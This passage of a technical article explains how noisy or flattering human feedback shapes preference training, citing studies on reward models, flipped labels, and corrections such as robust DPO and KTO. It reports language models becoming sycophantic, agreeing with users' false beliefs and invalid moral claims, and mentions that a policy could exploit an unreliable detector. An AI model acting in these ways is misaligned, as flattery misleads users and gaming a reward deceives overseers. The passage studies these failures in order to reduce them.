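Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for preference pairs. They assume unlimited data, which removes sampling error. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement with a false belief exactly when people favour it on average, measured in log-odds. When it does, weak optimisation increases agreement. The effect of strong optimisation is less predictable because a few replies with extreme scores can dominate.

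They also measured how often public reward models have this bias. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers drew several replies to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number they drew. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the reward favoured correction, and the same procedure made agreement less common.

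Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They choose the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the candle example, a penalty of 0.69 cancels the flattering reply's advantage and keeps its rate at 20%. The developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, because a policy could learn to exploit an unreliable detector. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a policy with it. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

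### How much people prefer agreement

The calculation assumes that users favour flattery, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

 That 2026 paper also notes that people sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

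Users are often right, however, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a grader judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the grader matched human judgements about 92% to 93% of the time. The researchers applied it to three public datasets: votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models; HH-RLHF, whose judges were paid crowdworkers; and Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

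| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was small, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the preference concerned claims on which agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's voters, who most resemble people clicking thumbs up or down in a chat product, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and their preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the stakes were high. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply to invalid moral claims. The datasets differ in their prompts and replies as well as their judges, so the gap cannot be attributed to the judges alone.

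Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason why users might be worse judges than independent annotators. A user who holds a mistaken belief may write it into a prompt and then approve the reply that shares it. An independent annotator would be less likely to hold that belief. This would affect nearly all thumbs data, because the person who rates a reply usually wrote the prompt. The researchers present the idea as a conjecture and did not test it.

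Feedback is also not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In some cases the score had little room to rise; one model, for example, already sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time before preference training.

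This weakens the claim that human feedback is the main reason chatbots flatter people, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues did not study a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product, and the April update changed a model that had already been through all these stages. Information about the user may also make a chatbot more sycophantic. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

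### What a thumbs-down is still good for

Discarding all user feedback would also lose correct labels. OpenAI still considers its thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who follows a chatbot's instructions and gets an error message, or clicks on a source and finds it does not exist, has evidence that a hired annotator might never see. The label is less reliable when the user is objecting to an unwelcome opinion. In the candle example, 40% of users disapprove of the accurate reply, and their thumbs-down would train the policy to stop mentioning the rent.

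A developer can inspect a reply that got a thumbs-down before using the rating as a training label. The reply becomes a bad example only if a reviewer or a program confirms the fault, not if the user merely disliked a correct answer. This takes more work than training directly on the ratings, and it misses flattering replies that nobody complained about. To find those, the developer has to check a sample of the replies that users liked, much as OpenAI's expert testers did when they noticed that a popular model felt wrong.

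## Experiments that flip labels on purpose, and corrections for noise

In a flip experiment, researchers reverse a known share of the labels in a dataset, train a model on the result, and test it on labels they left unchanged. Because they know how many errors they added, they can measure the effect on the model. Nobody knows how many of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in ChatGPT's April 2025 update were misleading, which is one reason nobody can say how much harm they did.

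The original labels contain some errors even before a researcher flips any. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are noise. If 25% are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at random, some flips correct wrong labels, so the total error rate is 0.25 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 35%. The test labels usually have the same kinds of errors, which limits the accuracy any model can reach.

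Most of these studies flip preference pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected outputs, so their results apply only indirectly to single good-or-bad labels.

### Swapped pairs and the reward margin

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected outputs in between 0% and 50% of the pairs, chosen at random. The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher a model scored the preferred output than the rejected one, on average, on unswapped test pairs. According to a fitted curve, swapping 16.3% of the training pairs halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma.

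Accuracy at choosing the preferred output fell more slowly. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell to chance.

A halved margin is not necessarily a serious problem, because the model can still rank the answers correctly. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time. The usual loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability matches the labels, which requires a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With 16.3% of labels swapped, that answer is labelled better only 77% of the time, and the best margin falls to 1.21. Even a perfect learner would therefore lose nearly half its margin. If all the scores shrink by half, the developer can compensate by halving β, the weight on the drift penalty.

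Wu's other measurements are better evidence of real damage. With 10% of training pairs swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on unswapped labels. With 30% swapped, it ranked 20% differently. Wu also used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers for each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on unswapped labels to judge the choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as swaps increased and disappeared at 50%.

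When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa's disagreement rose to 40%, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest margins. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so random swaps may understate the harm from real mistakes. Randomly swapping 30% of pairs also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29, perhaps because length is easy to learn when evidence about quality is weak.

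### People who did not notice a swapped choice

Wu also tested whether people would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants objected in 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

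Wu made the swap after people had chosen, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations described the answer the participant had really chosen. But a dataset would keep the wrong label whether the annotator missed the error or said nothing, so developers should not rely on annotators to catch errors in their own records. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. People might be better at noticing a reversed label on a single answer they had judged clearly bad, but Wu did not test this.

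### Errors that follow length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length and taught the model to prefer shorter answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO, Dr. DPO and their own method, GAPO. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs that are hard for the policy to fit. GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks most when the model's parameters move slightly in an unfavourable direction. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each policy's implied reward ranked correctly.

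| Method and type of flip | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

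For every method, flipping 20% of pairs by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO fell below both plain DPO and chance, probably because a consistent bias is easy to learn. Once the policy has learned it, the correctly labelled pairs look hard to fit, and Dr. DPO gives such pairs less weight.

The special methods did not clearly resist random flips better than DPO. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, DPO lost 6.3 points, Dr. DPO 7.4 and GAPO 7.0, so Dr. DPO and GAPO stayed ahead mainly because they started ahead. The same happened when Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% random flips. GAPO's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 35.7 to 27.8, and that of SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, from 32.1 to 25.1.

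Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF with deliberately flipped preference labels. The method limits how far a few pairs can dominate a training step, and they report that it withstood the flips better than DPO and several variants. They built their training pairs from the dataset's safety rankings and did not train on its safe-or-unsafe labels for single outputs.

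### From pairs to single labels

If a developer swaps a correct pair and then splits it into two labels, one label is falsely good and the other falsely bad, so the two kinds of error always rise together. They don't have to rise together in real good-or-bad labels. The labeller in the 1,000-output example, for instance, rejected 5% of good outputs and passed 10% of bad ones.

Rad and colleagues flipped labels on single outputs in their test with a faulty verifier, and false positives hurt a weak policy more than false negatives did. Im and Li's theory nearly applies to single labels too, because each prompt has only two possible answers, so swapping a pair amounts to reversing a yes-or-no label. They prove that if the two classes of prompt are well separated and there are enough training examples (N), error stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. The remaining gap from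 one half depends on √(log N/N), which shrinks about eightfold as N grows from 1,000 to 100,000. If the classes overlap more, the policy needs far more data to tolerate the same flip rate.

None of the flip tests described here trained a policy with KTO. There are mathematical reasons to expect KTO to tolerate some kinds of flipped labels, but they are easier to follow once a more general correction for label noise has been explained.

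### Undoing known flip rates

Natarajan and colleagues (2013) showed how to correct a classifier's loss for random flips when good and bad outputs have different, known flip rates. Let G be the loss an output would add if its label were good, and B the loss if its label were bad. The aim is to replace these with corrected losses, L_good and L_bad, whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label. For the labeller in the 1,000-output example, this means

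- for a good output, 0.95 L_good + 0.05 L_bad = G
- for a bad output, 0.10 L_good + 0.90 L_bad = B

Solving the two equations gives

- L_good = (0.90 G − 0.05 B) / 0.85
- L_bad = (0.95 B − 0.10 G) / 0.85

To check this for a good output, put both back into the first equation. The terms in B are −0.95 × 0.05 and +0.05 × 0.95, which cancel. The terms in G are 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.85, and dividing by 0.85 leaves exactly G. The same steps for a bad output leave B. For other flip rates, g on good outputs and b on bad ones, the formulas become

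- L_good = ((1 − b)G − gB) / (1 − g − b)
- L_bad = ((1 − g)B − bG) / (1 − g − b)

Suppose a reward model gives an output an 80% chance of being good. Under the classifier loss, G is 0.223 and B is 1.609, so L_good is 0.142 and L_bad is 1.772. If the output really is good, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.142 + 0.05 × 1.772 = 0.223, which equals G, the loss without flips.

The correction is right on average, but it makes individual examples noisier. If both flip rates are 40%, L_good is 3G − 2B, so a single label can have several times its normal influence. L_good also has no lower limit, because as the score of an output labelled good rises, G approaches zero while B keeps growing. A model that can memorise individual examples may keep lowering the loss by making its scores more and more extreme.

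### Estimating the flip rates

The most direct way to estimate flip rates is to have trusted reviewers recheck a sample. They have to calculate error rates separately for outputs that are truly good and truly bad, rather than for outputs labeled good and bad. In the 1,000-output example, a third of the bad labels are wrong, but the flip rate on good outputs is only 5%.

Small audits can give very imprecise rates. Suppose reviewers recheck all 135 bad labels in the example, but only 200 of the 865 good ones. On average, they would find about two false good labels. The estimated flip rate on bad outputs would be 0% if they found none, about 9% if they found two, and about 19% if they found five.

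Without an audit, a developer can estimate g and b by training an ordinary classifier on the noisy labels to predict the probability of a good label. That probability is 1 − g for an output that is certainly good and b for one that is certainly bad. The classifier's highest predictions therefore estimate 1 − g and its lowest estimate b, provided the data contains such clear cases and the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If several people have labelled each output, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate the error rates instead. Both approaches can fail when labellers share a systematic error.

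A wrong estimate of the flip rates distorts the scores. Suppose 5% of good outputs and 10% of bad outputs have flipped labels, but the developer believes the rate for good outputs is 15%. An output with a 90% chance of being good gets a good label 86.5% of the time. The correction would then give a probability of (0.865 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.15 − 0.10), or 102%. Since that is impossible, training pushes the output's score up without limit. Ignoring the flips gives 86.5%, which is too low. With enough data, neither mistake reverses the order of two outputs, but overcorrection can make a good answer and an excellent one both look certain to be good.

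### Why KTO tolerates uniform flips

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, KTO doesn't need this correction, at least on average. With both weights equal to 1 and z = β(r − z₀), KTO's loss is 1 − σ(z) for a good label and σ(z) for a bad one. The two always add up to 1. If ℓ is the loss with the correct label, the loss with the wrong label is therefore 1 − ℓ. When a share f of labels is flipped, the average loss is

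(1 − f)ℓ + f(1 − ℓ) = f + (1 − 2f)ℓ

Adding f, the fraction of labels flipped, to the loss does not affect training, and multiplying the loss by 1 − 2f does not move its minimum as long as f is below one half. With 20% flips, for example, a loss of 0.35 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.41.

Losses with a constant sum are called symmetric losses. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015) proved that they make classifiers tolerant of uniform random flips. The application to KTO above is derived from its formula, not from an experiment. It requires a reference point that does not depend on the labels. KTO meets this condition within each training step, because it sets z₀ without using the labels and then holds it constant.

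Flipped labels still increase the number of examples needed for training. When a fraction f of the labels is flipped, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2f of its normal size, but the random variation between examples does not shrink. An equally reliable update therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many examples, which is about 3 times as many with 20% flips and 25 times as many with 40%.

The argument fails if the weights differ. Suppose 10% of bad outputs get a good label. On average, KTO then makes a bad output less likely only if 0.9λ_U > 0.1λ_D, and makes it more likely if good labels have more than nine times the weight of bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a ratio of 13.33 in their most unequal experiment, but they had also discarded 90% of the examples labelled good, including most of those labelled good by mistake.

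It also fails if good and bad outputs have different flip rates. With equal weights, KTO raises the probability of an output when its label is more likely to be good than bad. If 40% of good outputs get a bad label and no bad outputs get a good one, KTO raises the probability only of outputs that are more than 83% likely to be good, and lowers it for an output that is 80% likely to be good. Treating users' silence as a bad label is an extreme case of this problem.

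Systematic errors can reverse the direction of training. The labeller who passed 60% of bad answers that flattered the user has a flip rate f of 0.6 on those answers. Because f is above one half, 1 − 2f is negative (−0.2), and KTO makes those answers more likely.

The logistic loss used by ordinary classifiers and DPO is not symmetric, because the sum of its losses for a good and a bad label changes with the score, from 1.39 at a score of 0 to 2.25 at a score of 2. Flips therefore penalise confident scores and pull them towards zero. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a single pair whose correct order was certain. With 20% flips, the trained probability settled near 80%, and with 40% flips it settled near 60%. The order was still right, but the model treated a certain preference as a divided one. KTO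 has the opposite fault of pushing a genuinely divided preference towards certainty.

### How the remedies compare

Label smoothing is the simplest remedy for label noise in preference pairs. It assumes a flip rate ε and replaces each pair's loss ℓ with (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′, where ℓ′ is the loss for the reversed pair. Randomly flipping a share ε of the pairs changes the loss in the same way on average, so label smoothing can discourage overconfidence but cannot undo the effect of flips.

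Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, applies the 2013 correction to pairs with a single flip rate:

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing and robust DPO change the strength of training updates in opposite directions. In ordinary DPO, this strength is 1 − p, where p is the policy's predicted probability that the label is right. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Human Preferences Flip* that label smoothing subtracts ε from this strength, while robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, robust DPO adds 0.33, so it keeps updating the policy even on pairs that the policy already ranks with near certainty.

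Wang and colleagues adjust the prediction instead of the loss. Their method, UDPO, minimizes −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)), the negative log probability of the observed label after possible flips. Updates shrink when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, much as in KTO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's.

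| Method | HH-RLHF, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing made almost no difference. With 40% of labels flipped on HH-RLHF, robust DPO lost 3.6 points while DPO lost 15.6, which is good evidence for the correction. But on TL;DR, robust DPO was already 13.7 points ahead with no labels flipped. That lead may come partly from correcting errors in the original data and partly from stronger updates that would also help on clean data.

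The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are puzzling in the same way. When Liu and colleagues added no flips, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 26.6% of test prompts after DPO, according to one of their two automatic judges. The figure was 37.9% with label smoothing and 6.6% with robust DPO. These rates count only unsafe answers, so a model that refused every request would score very well.

For reward models, the corrections helped less. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 20 answers. Averaged over both datasets and all flip rates, the Llama model's win rate was 75.5% with the plain loss and 75.7% with either smoothing or the 2013 correction. A small gain is roughly what one would expect, because choosing the best answer depends only on the order of the scores, and random flips mostly change their size. Wang and colleagues' own loss reached 79.4%.

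They also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm to their method, assuming that one answer in every pair is certainly better. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer answer A, no labels are flipped, and the developer sets the assumed flip rate ε to 0.4. The method can then predict at most 60% agreement with any label, so it treats the 70% majority as unanimous.

Some datasets record how strongly annotators preferred an answer, so the amount of smoothing can depend on the strength of the preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that treats "significantly better" as a 95% preference and "negligibly better" as a 65% one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues object that developers choose such numbers arbitrarily, and propose learning the boundaries between the grades from the data.

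Models of example-dependent flips estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Xu and colleagues estimate this rate from features such as the answers' lengths, and train the flip model alongside the policy. When the estimated rate exceeds one half, training reverses the label. With 40% of pairs flipped in UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly after this training, compared with 65.0% after DPO and 64.0% after robust DPO.

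The test favoured their method, however, because a simple formula based on length and other features decided which pairs to flip, and the flip model used the same type of formula. Real errors may depend on features that nobody has thought to include. Also, if users approve of flattering answers, the labels alone don't show whether users are overrating flattery or simply like it. A flip model can separate errors from preferences only with outside evidence, such as checked facts.

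Filtering out suspicious examples has a similar problem. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of pairs at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the fifth that GAPO weighted least were flipped. Deleting that fifth would lower the overall flip rate only to about 17.5%, and 70% of the deleted pairs would have been correct. When detection is this weak, reducing the weight of doubtful examples is safer than discarding them.

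Relabelling takes more work but can be efficient if reviewers know where to look. In the 1,000-output example, rechecking only the 135 outputs labelled bad would find 45 of the 55 errors. Manual inspection can also reveal faults that no assumed flip rate would describe. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.
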